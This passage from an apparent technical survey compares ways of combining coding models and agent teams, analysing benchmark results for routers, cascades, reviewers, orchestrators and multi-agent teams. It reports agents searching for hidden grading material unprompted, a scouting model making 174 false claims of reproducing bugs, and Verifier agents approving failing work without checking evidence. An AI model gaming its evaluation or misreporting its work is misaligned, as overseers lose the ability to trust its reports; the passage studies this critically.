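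Many pairs leave less room for improvement than this. If model A solves every task that model B solves, a perfect selector between them scores the same as A. NS and colleagues also used published results on three benchmarks to calculate the share of a weaker model's solved tasks that a stronger model had also solved. The average was 94% on SWE-bench Verified, 91% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 77% on SWE-bench Pro. When they formed groups with one frontier model from each company, the figure was still 90 to 93%.

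### The same model twice

Running both A and B on every task costs about twice as much as running A once, if their prices are similar. The fair comparison for the 70 is therefore the tasks A solves in at least one of two attempts, since a second attempt also solves some tasks the first missed.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the two pass rates and $d$ the share of tasks on which A and B get different results. Let $f$ be the share on which two attempts by A get different results. On average, half of those are tasks where the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed. The coverage of the two strategies is then

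$$C_{AB} = \frac{a + b + d}{2}, \qquad C_{AA} = a + \frac{f}{2}$$

and B is the better second attempt only if

$$d - f > a - b$$

Compared with rerunning A, switching to B has to add enough disagreement to make up for B's lower pass rate.

Liu and Han's study of harnesses gives rough figures for these effects. On their hard tasks, a rerun typically flipped 13% of outcomes and a change of model flipped 26%. If $f$ is 13%, two attempts by A cover 66.5 tasks, so A could have supplied 6.5 of the 10 extra tasks without a second model. With the same $f$, two attempts by Opus 4.6 would cover about 66% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 69% for Opus and GPT-5.2 together. NS and colleagues ran each model alone only once, so the true $f$ for Opus can't be calculated from their data. If it were 19%, two attempts by Opus would cover as many tasks as the mixed pair.

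Coverage still assumes a perfect selector. Two attempts by A both succeed on 53.5 tasks and disagree on 13, which gives a score of $53.5 + 13q$:

| Selector accuracy $q$ | One attempt each by A and B | Two attempts by A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| 0.6 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| 0.8 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| 1.0 | 70.0 | 66.5 |

With a selector that is right less than about 71% of the time, it is better to run A again than to bring in B, even though A and B cover more tasks. A mediocre selector does more damage when the candidates disagree more. (The table assumes that the selector is equally accurate on both kinds of dispute, which may not hold, because two patches from one model could be harder to tell apart.)

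An experiment could test whether combining models helps more than repeating the best one by giving one attempt to each of $N$ models and $N$ attempts to the best of them, on the same tasks and with the same selector. None of the evaluations of combined systems described below includes this control. Routers don't need it because they use only one attempt per task, so the fair comparison is one attempt by the best model.

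### Choosing a model before the work starts

A router chooses one model for a task, using the task's description and some record of how each model did on earlier tasks. The router in *Scrouting* is a typical design. For each model, it stores a base success rate and two average embeddings, one for the tasks the model solved and one for those it failed. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. The router compares a new task with both averages and estimates the model's chance of success. It then picks the cheapest model whose estimate is at least 30%.

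Before building it, NS and colleagues tried several standard routers on the published results for the three benchmarks. The best router's scores differed from those of always using the strongest model by −0.6, +1.0 and −0.4 points, all within chance. An issue report often doesn't contain the information a router needs. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Router* that similar reports can describe a one-line typo or a fault that requires changes to several modules.

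Models' past results can also be a poor guide to which one to use. In the public results that NS and colleagues collected, Opus 4.6 scored 72% and GPT-5.2 scored 67%. On 100 newly gathered Python bugs from 2026, GPT-5.2 scored highest of four models at 61% and Opus scored lowest at 48%. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus was ahead again by 7 points. A router that had learned either ranking would have favored the lower-scoring model in at least one of these comparisons.

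NS and colleagues had a small 7-billion-parameter model explore the repository first to give the router more information. The small model writes about a page of notes with the suspected files, a test meant to reproduce the bug, and any dead ends. The router chooses a model using the issue text and the small model's internal activations, and the chosen model receives the notes. In 249 of the 266 tasks, the notes included a claim that the bug had been reproduced. When software reran the tests, it confirmed only 50 of these claims, and 174 were demonstrably false. The system deletes the false claims before it passes the notes on.

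The whole system solved 159 of the 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while Opus 4.6 solved 158 at $1.27. But the router sent 263 of the tasks to the cheapest model, Kimi K2.5. When Kimi K2.5 was given all 266 tasks with the notes, it also solved 159. NS and colleagues say that routing added nothing to the score and credit the notes instead.

The notes' contribution is also uncertain. Kimi K2.5 without notes solved 149 tasks at $0.19 per solved task, so most of the saving comes from Kimi's price. Of the 263 tasks that the router sent to Kimi, it solved 35 only with the notes and 25 only without them, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.245). On the newly gathered bugs, notes raised three models' scores by 2 to 5 points and lowered GPT-5.2's by 4, but no change was significant.

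### Starting cheap and escalating

A cascade chooses a model later than a router does, once there is some work to judge. GitHub added a cascade to its Copilot coding product in September 2026 as part of a preview feature called *Project HydraFusion*. An efficient model drafts a complete solution, and a quality gate then accepts the draft or passes the task to a stronger model. For each request, HydraFusion chooses among this cascade, a single model, and draft and critique.

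Son and colleagues choose between a cheap and an expensive model after only a few steps. The cheap model works on the task for up to four turns, and a small model then estimates from the record whether it will succeed. If the estimate is above a threshold, the cheap model continues. Otherwise the expensive model starts again from the original issue, without the cheap model's work, because a strong model that reads a weaker one's reasoning tends to pick up its mistakes.

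The price differences make cascades attractive. In Son and colleagues' runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% for $391 and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% for $23. A perfect gate would let DeepSeek attempt everything and send only its failures to Gemini. At average prices that comes to about $170, less than half of Gemini's bill, and the score would be at least Gemini's. (The real bill would probably be higher, since hard tasks tend to take more steps.)

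Real gates make two kinds of error. When a gate accepts a bad draft, the system fails a task that the strong model might have solved. When it rejects a good draft, the unnecessary call to the strong model adds cost, and the system fails the task if the strong model does.

Son and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker never does worse when it sees the cheap model's first steps in addition to the issue. This old result in decision theory does not cover a gate that must learn from limited data. Given one trial that will succeed and one that will fail, their trained gates rank the two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

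Such a gate can still save money. Son and colleagues summarise the trade-off between cost and pass rate in one number, which is 1 if a system gets the expensive model's pass rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek as the cheap model, letting the gate read the first two turns raised this number from 0.63 to 0.78 on 100 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On artificial bugs from repositories outside the training set, with GPT-5-mini as the cheap model, letting it read the first turns lowered the number from 0.63 to between 0.48 and 0.55. The gate was trained on the other 400 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and since all 500 come from 12 projects, its training data probably included other issues from the same codebases, which may explain part of the difference.

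At some thresholds the cascade scored slightly higher than Gemini alone. This is weak evidence of a gain in peak capability, because each of the 100 tasks is worth a full point and those thresholds could be identified only after seeing the results. Son and colleagues also did not test DeepSeek with more attempts, although 17 DeepSeek attempts cost as much as one Gemini attempt.

### One model writes, another reviews

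In draft and critique, a second model reads a finished draft and looks for faults. GitHub uses a critic from a different model family than the drafter and gives it no tools, so it cannot change the repository. The drafting model then revises once. This fails when the critic overlooks a bug, or when it objects to correct code and the drafter changes it.

Miller (2026), in *Review Beats Planning*, tested whether a second model helps more before or after the code is written. He used two open-weight models, a coding specialist with 14 billion parameters and a generalist with 32 billion, on 164 short Python functions from the HumanEval+ benchmark.

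| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 78.0% |
| Generalist alone | 84.1% |
| Generalist plans, specialist writes | 75.6% |
| Both write, then compare and combine | 86.6% |
| Specialist writes, generalist reviews, specialist fixes | 87.8% |
| The same, with retries on the examples in the task | 90.2% |

With a plan, the specialist failed 15 tasks that it had solved alone. In 7 of them, the planner suggested a library function, and the specialist used it without importing it. In another, the planner corrected a deliberately misspelled variable name, so the function no longer matched its specification. Miller counts 14 tasks that the specialist solved only with a plan, which would make the net loss one task, but the difference in pass rates corresponds to a net loss of four. Either loss is small for 164 tasks, so the evidence that planning does harm is weak.

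The gain from review is larger, but the usual figure overstates the method's benefit. Review added 9.8 points to the specialist's score, but the combined system beat the generalist alone by only 3.7 points, or six tasks. Miller also turned the generalist's reasoning mode off when it worked alone and on when it reviewed, so the extra reasoning may account for those six tasks. A fair test would let the generalist reason, write the code and review its own draft.

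Review helped less on a second benchmark, MBPP+, raising the specialist's score from 67.5% to 69.8%. Most of the benchmark's 378 tasks have a one-line description, and Miller thinks review helped less because a reviewer needs a detailed specification to judge code against. When he had the generalist write out the missing details first, the score did not improve.

Many developers have an expensive model plan and a cheap one write the code anyway, mainly to save money. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks*, a developer's blog post from April 2026, reports results for several such pairings. Each pairing built a small chat application in the web framework Ruby on Rails, and the developer used a rubric to score the result out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 alone, in the OpenCode harness, scored 97, took 18 minutes and cost about $4.

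The planner never handed work to a second model in the seven runs that allowed it, although the prompts urged it to. The developer then banned the planner from writing code, and the seven combinations scored between 90 and 95. In a last round, Opus wrote detailed instructions for separate OpenCode sessions. With Kimi K2.6 as the coder, this setup matched the score of 97 but cost $5 to $7 and took 30 to 40 minutes. Kimi's work accounted for 37 cents of the cost, and Opus's planning for nearly all the rest.

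The cheaper models did benefit from Opus's instructions. Kimi K2.6 rose from 87 alone to 97, and Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 71 to 94. Good instructions brought the weaker models up to about the planner's level but never past it. The test left almost no room to beat Opus, which alone scored 3 points below the maximum, and it covered one easy project, scored by one developer. It also shows how easily people can credit the wrong model. In earlier rounds, runs that listed DeepSeek V4 Pro as the coder seemed to finish, but every call to DeepSeek had failed and Opus had written all of the code.

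### Switching models in the middle of a trial

In August 2025 the SWE-bench team tested a simple way to combine two models. At each step of a trial, mini-SWE-agent picked GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 at random and sent it the whole conversation so far. Neither model had an assigned role.

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the mixture of Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 solved 39, compared with 33 for Sonnet 4 alone and 32 for GPT-5 alone. When the team alternated the two models on all 500 tasks, the system solved 333 (66.6%), slightly more than either model alone. It cost about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the costs of the two models. Since the team didn't pay for two attempts per task, the lead is not just the effect of a bigger budget. It could still be partly luck, because the score has a standard error of about 2 points.

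No other combination beat its best member on the 50 tasks. GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31, while the two alone solved 32 and 29. GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano solved 20, while the two alone solved 32 and 16. The SWE-bench team noted that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were the only two models in close competition. This agrees with the condition derived above, where a large gap $a - b$ cancels the benefit of disagreement. These models are now long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

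A natural improvement is to replace the coin with a trained selector. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells one called Fugu, and its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how it works. At every turn, a small language model processes the conversation, and an added output layer gives each available model a score. The system then sends the turn to the selected model. The small model writes no text, so choosing a model adds little delay.

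Training has two stages. Sakana AI first runs every available model several times on each of many questions with known answers. If model $j$ has an average score of $\bar r_{ij}$ on question $i$, the selector learns to choose it with probability

$$p_i(j) = \frac{e^{\bar r_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar r_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where a small $\tau$ concentrates the choice on the best model. These target probabilities tell the selector how much better one model is than another, and also when two are about equally good. The second stage uses complete coding sessions with tools and files. Sakana AI makes many slightly altered copies of the selector, measures how many tasks each copy finishes, and averages the best copies to start the next round. This stage matters because some models plan well but handle tools badly, which single questions don't reveal.

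On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fugu scored 80.2%, against 78.2% for GPT-5.5, the best model it could call. Sakana AI found that Fugu typically used GPT-5.5 to build and Claude Opus 4.8 at critical points in debugging. In one task, GPT-5.5 ran into a merge conflict, and Fugu switched to Opus, which found that neither branch contained the right solution and worked out a new one.

On SWE-Bench Pro, however, Fugu scored 59.0%. Opus 4.8, which was available to it at every step, has a reported score of 69.2% by itself. If that figure holds in Sakana AI's harness, always picking Opus would have scored about 10 points higher than the trained selector. The formula $45 + 25q$ gives this kind of loss when $q$ is too low, and a bad choice at one step can also spoil the steps after it.

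### A model that directs other models

Sakana AI's larger system, Fugu-Ultra, writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies an instruction, the model that will carry it out, and which earlier results that model may see. The last step's output is the answer. A plan can be a cascade, a critique, several independent attempts with a final judge, or something else that suits the task. Teams of agents use similar plans for a different purpose, to divide a large job into separate pieces.

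Fugu-Ultra learned to write such plans by trial and error, with a reward of 0 for a plan that software could not parse, 0.5 for a valid plan with a wrong result, and 1 for a correct result. Within a plan, Sakana AI lets each model see only its own actions and the results on its list. If every model saw everything, the first one to act would set the direction and the others would follow, which Sakana AI calls orchestration collapse.

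An example from SWE-Bench Pro shows why combining models can help. A user of Teleport, an access tool, got a validation error when adding a second login device. Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server code but couldn't find the cause. Fugu-Ultra then assigned GPT-5.5 to examine the issue from a clean start. GPT-5.5 found that the server error was a symptom of a concurrency bug in the client, and Opus used this finding to write the fix. A fresh attempt by Opus might also have found the bug, so we can't tell from this example whether the different model or the clean start made the difference.

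| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single model in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu-Ultra scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, the best model in its pool. But Opus 4.8's score of 69.2 comes from its provider, while Sakana AI ran Fugu-Ultra in mini-SWE-agent. Differences in harness and settings can move a score by a few points, as the comparisons of harnesses showed, so the true lead could be smaller or larger.

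Sakana AI also gives no cost per task for these results, and a five-step plan can involve several long sessions with frontier models. The relevant comparison would be Opus 4.8 with the same budget. If rerunning Opus changed the outcome on 13% of tasks, at least one of two attempts would solve 75.7% of them. A selector that picked correctly in 85% of the tasks where only one attempt succeeded would then reach 73.7%, the same as Fugu-Ultra. That accuracy would be hard to achieve, but a budget that covers five steps could also cover more than two attempts.

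One of Sakana AI's experiments ran all systems in the same harness. Each system had 123 attempts to improve the training program of a small language model, with equal computing time per experiment, and Sakana AI repeated this three times. The trained model's average prediction error was 0.9774 bits per byte with Fugu-Ultra (standard deviation 0.0019) and 0.9781 with the best single model (standard deviation 0.0011). Sakana AI presents this as evidence that orchestration beats any single model, but the difference of 0.0007 is smaller than either system's standard deviation across runs.

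Sakana AI has since released newer versions. According to its *Sakana Fugu* product page, Fugu Ultra v2.0 has the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which is the company's own internal test. Its pool excludes Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so its scores don't show how well orchestration could do with every model on the market. Another version, Fugu Max, uses many open-weight models and costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Sakana AI claims first place for it on six benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, but compares it with models in a similar price range, so the claim is about value for money. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the system uses, not just the price per token.

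### Higher scores and lower costs

Results for combined systems often mix a change in score with a change in cost. GitHub reports both changes for HydraFusion against the same model, which makes them easy to tell apart.

| Combined system and test | Compared with | Score difference in points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HydraFusion, TerminalBench 2.1 | Claude Opus 5 | +4.9 | 67% lower |
| HydraFusion, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 5 | −1.5 | 36% lower |
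| HydraFusion, CheckpointBench | Claude Opus 5 | −0.1 | 65% lower |
| Kimi K2.5 with scouting notes and router, SWE-bench Pro (Python) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.4 | 82% lower |
| Fugu-Ultra, SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.5 | no figure |
| Opus 4.7 directing Kimi K2.6, Rails application | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 25 to 75% higher |

HydraFusion scored within 1.5 points of Opus 5 on DeepSWE and CheckpointBench and beat it by 4.9 points on TerminalBench. DeepSWE consists of hard repository tasks, and CheckpointBench is GitHub's own collection based on real Copilot sessions. GitHub repeatedly refined the system on these three benchmarks and reports the best configuration it found, which tends to overstate the score on new tasks. The TerminalBench gain amounts to only four or five tasks if version 2.1 has about as many tasks as the 89 in version 2.0.

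The savings are large enough that some would probably remain on new tasks, but combining models may not have produced them. In *Scrouting*, the cheap model alone accounted for most of the saving. Checking this for HydraFusion would require the score and cost of each cheaper model in its pool on the same tasks. GitHub names GPT-5.6 Sol as a second baseline but reports percentage savings only against Opus 5.

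GitHub ran all models at a medium level of reasoning, but a user who wants the highest score would let Opus 5 reason for longer. HydraFusion might then lose its lead on TerminalBench. The models in HydraFusion could also reason for longer, though, and the published figures aren't enough to predict which would gain more.

Both kinds of gain raise frontier capability $F(B)$, the best score available within a budget $B$, but at different budgets. With about 14 cents per task on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a user of *Scrouting*'s models could score 56.0% with Kimi K2.5 alone and 59.8% with Kimi and the scouting notes, if that difference is real. With 76 cents, the user could run Opus 4.6 once and score 59.4%, or run Kimi with the notes five times and choose among the patches. NS and colleagues did not test the last option, so the best score at 76 cents is unknown even for this small set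 of models.

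## Dividing work among several agents

A team of agents splits a task and works on the parts at the same time, often with several copies of the same model. This is meant for jobs that would overflow one agent's context window or take it too long. Routers, cascades and critics instead apply several models to the whole task.

### How a team works

The AI company Cohere built a simple team harness for its study *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, October 2026). A lead agent receives the task and has a tool for starting workers. The lead writes each worker an assignment in plain language, and the worker starts with only that assignment in its context window. All agents edit the same files in one container. When a worker finishes, the harness passes its last message to the lead, which can give the worker more to do or start another one.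 The lead combines the results, tests the program and submits it.

Mistakes tend to arise when work passes from one agent to another. Two workers may make conflicting edits. The lead may omit a known requirement from an assignment. A checker may approve incorrect work.

Software can automatically merge agents' edits even when the parts don't fit together. In *CodeCRDT*, a 2025 experiment with parallel agents, every merge succeeded, but a preliminary inspection suggested that 5–10% of the results had conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types.

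### Cohere's comparison on ProgramBench

Samway and colleagues tested their teams on ProgramBench. In each of its 200 tasks, the agents get a finished program that they may run but not read, and they must write new code that behaves the same way. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology news site, explains that the score is the average share of hidden tests that the new programs pass. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the programs are complete.

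Every agent in the main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort. Some systems received minimal instructions, while others received phased instructions to investigate and plan, then write the code, then verify it. The lead agent either waited for its workers or kept working alongside them. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
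|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, minimal instructions | 52.1% | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Team, minimal instructions, lead waits | 61.8% | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Team, minimal instructions, lead keeps working | 55.9% | $0.91 | 2.6 |
| Single agent, phased instructions | 57.7% | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team, phased instructions, lead waits | 63.1% | $2.29 | 9.5 |
| Team, phased instructions, lead keeps working | 63.2% | $2.55 | 7.6 |
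| Team, workers only investigate and plan, lead keeps working | 63.6% | $1.24 | 5.1 |

When the lead agent waited, the team beat the single agent by 9.7 points with minimal instructions and by 5.4 points with phased ones. Teams that could use workers in every phase cost about four to seven times as much as the single agent with the same instructions.

Better instructions alone raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points for an extra 14 cents per task, more than half the 9.7 points the team gained for an extra $1.04. A study that used only minimal instructions would have overstated the benefit of using a team.

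Every team in the table was also slower than the single agent, despite working in parallel, because the total amount of work grew so much. Under phased instructions, the single agent made 22 tool calls per task and the team with a waiting lead made about 118. A lead that kept working was faster than one that waited, but under minimal instructions it often acted on partial results or submitted before its workers had finished. Under phased instructions, it had to collect every report first, and the gap in scores disappeared.

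Samway and colleagues also restricted workers to one phase at a time. Workers that only investigated and planned matched the full team at half the cost, about $249 for the whole benchmark compared with $510. The score was 59.3% with workers that only wrote code and 59.1% with workers that only verified. Investigation helps on ProgramBench because the agents have to run the original program to discover what it does. Several workers can try different commands at once, and the lead can then write the whole program using what they found.

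### Cheap workers under a strong lead

Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, costs a twentieth as much as Sol per input token. A team with a Sol lead and Luna workers that only investigated and planned scored 60.5% at $0.50 per task, which was 2.8 points higher and 12 cents more expensive than the single Sol agent. The all-Sol team with the same division of work gained 5.9 points over the single agent for 86 extra cents. The team with Luna workers thus achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its added cost.

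When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team scored 56.3%, less than Sol alone. A strong lead can check a doubtful report against the original program, but faulty code stays in the result unless the lead notices the fault. On ProgramBench, the common pairing of an expensive planner with a cheap coder would give the cheap model the role in which it lowers the score most.

Cheap workers also couldn't make up for a weaker lead. Terra, the middle model, scored 51.6% with Luna planners, well below Sol working alone.

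In a further experiment, Samway and colleagues fixed the number of Luna workers at 2, 4, 8 or 16. When the workers were planners, the score rose from 59.6% with two to 61.8% with sixteen. Each planner ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so a bigger team gave the lead more information. When the workers wrote code, the score stopped rising after four. As the team grew, their assignments became shorter and Luna's share of the edits rose from 54% with two workers to 85% with sixteen. But the lead ran the original program only five or six times in its final check, whether it had two modules to combine or sixteen.

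Cohere's main result is that a Sol lead with sixteen Luna planners comes within 1.4 points of the most expensive all-Sol team at 70% lower cost. Compared with the all-Sol team whose workers only planned, the mixed team costs 38% less and scores 1.8 points lower. The fixed-size teams also ran only once.

Samway and colleagues measure the value of extra spending as

$$\eta = \frac{R_{\text{team}} - R_{\text{solo}}}{C_{\text{team}} - C_{\text{solo}}}$$

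where $R$ is the score and $C$ the cost of the whole benchmark. With a lead that waits, Luna planners gain 51 points per $100 and Sol planners 3.8, a ratio of 13. But the team with Luna planners cost only about $5 more than the single agent over all 200 tasks. With such a small denominator, a slight change in either bill would change the ratio a great deal.

### The same budget for a single agent

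Samway and colleagues state that they did not match the total budgets of single agents and teams. Under phased instructions, the single agent stopped on its own after spending 38 cents. The team with a waiting lead spent $2.29, enough for six of the single agent's attempts.

Their data on repeated runs allow a rough estimate of what several attempts could achieve. The single agent's score on a task differed between two runs by 6.6 points on average. The better score is half that difference above the mean of the two, so always choosing the better run would raise the average from 57.7% to 61.0%. If scores vary between runs roughly as a normal distribution, the best of three attempts would average 62.7% and the best of six 65.1%. Six attempts would cost the same as the $2.29 team, and the best of them would then score 2 points higher on average.

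No real selector is perfect, but selection is unusually easy on ProgramBench because a system can run every candidate and the original program on the same inputs and count the differences. The single agent could also have spent more by reasoning at a higher setting. The study shows that spending more on a team can raise the ProgramBench score, but not that a team is the best way to spend the money, because these alternatives haven't been tested.

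This objection is weaker against the result for cheap planners, because a second attempt by Sol would bring the cost to 76 cents per task, while the team with Luna planners cost 50 cents.

### Two agents without a lead

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well two agents work together when neither is in charge. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries, and each task consists of two features that are compatible but usually touch the same code. Each agent implements one feature in its own copy of the repository, and the two can send each other messages. Software then merges their patches and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

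| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

The paper gives this loss as an average of 30% in its abstract, around 50% for the leading models in its main text, and 41% in an appendix. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, one of the researchers says that agents lose "nearly half their capability". The raw counts support that description, since single agents solved 1,039 tasks across the five models and pairs solved 558, a loss of 46%. The 41% figure gives each band of difficulty equal weight. The 30% figure doesn't follow from the published counts, whether one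 pools the models or averages their losses.

Messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging. In one trial, an agent rewrote a class in the region where its partner had added two functions. The changes merged with no reported conflicts, but the program crashed because the functions were gone. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and most often found that an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist.

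On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added a feature, some decline was inevitable, because more had to go right. But if each feature succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four, and the larger teams did worse than that.

CooperBench and Cohere's study conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they test different setups. Cohere's workers share one set of files, and a lead agent that is given the whole task tests the combined program before submitting it. In CooperBench, each agent is given only its own feature, and no agent sees the merged code before it is graded. A feature changes 52 lines on average, so a single agent can easily handle both features in a task. The models it tested are also about a year old, and newer ones may coordinate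 better.

### Passing on requirements and checking the result

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) forces agents to pass information between roles. A Planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit code. An Executor edits the code but sees only a short brief and the Planner's messages. A Verifier reads the requirements and the Executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the work. Operating-system permissions enforce these limits.

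Much of the information doesn't seem to reach the code. Over 792 trials, the Planners' messages contained an average of 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, while the Executors' commands and their output contained 24%. The real loss is probably smaller, since an Executor can follow a requirement without repeating its words.

Verification was weak too. In an experiment that assigned three small models to the roles in all 27 possible ways, Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the automatic grader. The rate was 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some Verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that the work was finished. The 49.4% covers only trials in which the Verifier gave a verdict, and it falls to 22.3% if a missing verdict counts as not approving. Larger models might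 be stricter, but the experiment didn't include any.

It is unclear whether a team should have such a Verifier. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the three Verifiers, so this may be an unusually bad case. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench trials from six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the Verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points.

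The same reanalysis shows how a grading rule can make a team look better than it is. Under TeamBench's default grader, full teams passed 35.4% of the trials and single agents with all the information passed 15.9%. Much of the gap arose because single agents often omitted the formal sign-off that is the Verifier's job. Counting trials that failed only for this reason as passes changed the rates to 36.0% for teams and 31.1% for single agents, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). On a larger set of 155 tasks, Kim and colleagues found an average team advantage of 0.5 points, which was also not significant.

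These comparisons don't give the single agent and the team equal budgets either. Kim and colleagues did give a single agent a second pass on a small subset of tasks, and report that the team still led. That subset also has 28 tasks, so missing sign-offs may explain part of the lead there too.

The choice of Planner mattered little in TeamBench, which fits Cohere's finding that the planner can be a cheap model. A team with Google's model as Planner and Anthropic's in the other two roles solved 26.7% of 25 tasks for $20.52, while an all-Anthropic team solved 22.7% for $39.58. The scores differ by one task, and the ranking of the 27 combinations changed a lot between repeats, so the saving is more interesting than the difference in score.

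### Messages, shared files and coordinators

A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that could communicate, or 28 for eight agents and 120 for sixteen. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, measured how much of this possible communication occurs. They logged every message, file write and file read in 1,902 team trials with up to 16 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The number of direct messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, largely because the agents began by introducing themselves to each other. In the largest teams, the growth levelled off as agents switched to broadcasts. Agents exchanged many messages on tasks built around a shared specification but few on tasks in which each part feeds the next.

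Shared files can replace many of these messages. They cut output tokens by about 42% on message-heavy work with eight agents, but added overhead on tasks where the agents already coordinated through files. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reports that a shared log of what each agent is doing reduced duplicate and conflicting work.

Cohere's results also suggest that more communication between agents helps little. When Samway and colleagues let agents message each other while they worked, all-Sol teams scored about the same as without messaging, and all-Luna teams scored 7.1 points lower. About half of the Luna workers' messages failed, usually because the worker misused the messaging tool or addressed an agent that didn't exist.

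In Destefanis and Aste's trials, naming one agent as coordinator brought no reliable improvement, and the other agents didn't start routing their messages through it. This doesn't contradict Cohere's results, because a title in a prompt gives an agent much less control than Cohere's lead has. In Cohere's harness, only the lead can create workers, and it writes their assignments and receives their reports.

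Destefanis and Aste also noticed that agents searched for hidden grading material without being prompted to. They replaced the material with marked placeholder files and ran 244 more trials, and agents still tried to access it in about four-fifths of them. Anyone who reports a team's score therefore has to check which files the lead and every worker opened.

### When a team raises the score

A team helps most when its workers can supply something that a single agent lacks. On ProgramBench, this was information about the original program. Samway and colleagues also tested Commit0-Lite, in which agents fill in 16 Python libraries. The agents receive the file layout and tests in advance, so they have little to investigate. Writing code was the best single phase to delegate in eight of ten settings, but this is weak evidence because Sol already had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 tasks.

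The lead must also delegate work and be able to use the results. On a 30-task subset of ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.7 started only 0.3 workers per task under minimal instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily under phased instructions, but its team scored 4.0 points below the single agent. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times the cost.

The studies disagree about whether teams of agents help more on easy or hard tasks. Samway and colleagues generally saw the largest gains on easy programs. Kim and colleagues sorted their 155 tasks by the single agent's score and found that teams gained 15.7 points on the lowest fifth and lost 7 to 10 points on the upper three-fifths. They conclude that teams help where single agents struggle. Part of that pattern may come from the sorting. A single agent's lowest scores partly reflect bad luck and its highest scores good luck, so a second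 system of equal ability would appear to gain on the lowest-scoring tasks and lose on the highest-scoring ones. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of single-agent trials would remove this effect.

Current evidence suggests that a team of agents is most likely to raise a score when the task needs a lot of independent investigation and one strong agent combines the findings. A team is likely to lower the score when agents edit overlapping code in isolation, or when weaker models write code that the lead agent could have written better.

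A team of agents raises frontier capability $F(B)$ only if it outperforms every other use of the same budget, including repeated attempts by its lead agent working alone. Comparing Cohere's all-Sol teams with such repeated attempts would require only more single-agent runs and a program to choose among the results.

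## Tools, internet access and written project guidance

A benchmark's builders decide which tools the models and agents can call, whether they can reach the internet, and whether they get written guidance about the project or the kind of work. These choices set $t$ and $c$ in the function $S$.

### Shells and specialised tools

A model with a shell works by typing commands, as a programmer does in a terminal. Many harnesses add typed tools, each a named function with fixed arguments, for jobs such as reading a file, searching the code or replacing one string with another. Typed tools can prevent mistakes that a shell allows, for example by blocking edits to a file the model hasn't read. But their definitions use tokens at every step. In Liu and Han's trials with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions added up to about 1.5 million tokens over an average trial of 88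 steps, although providers charge less for repeated text.

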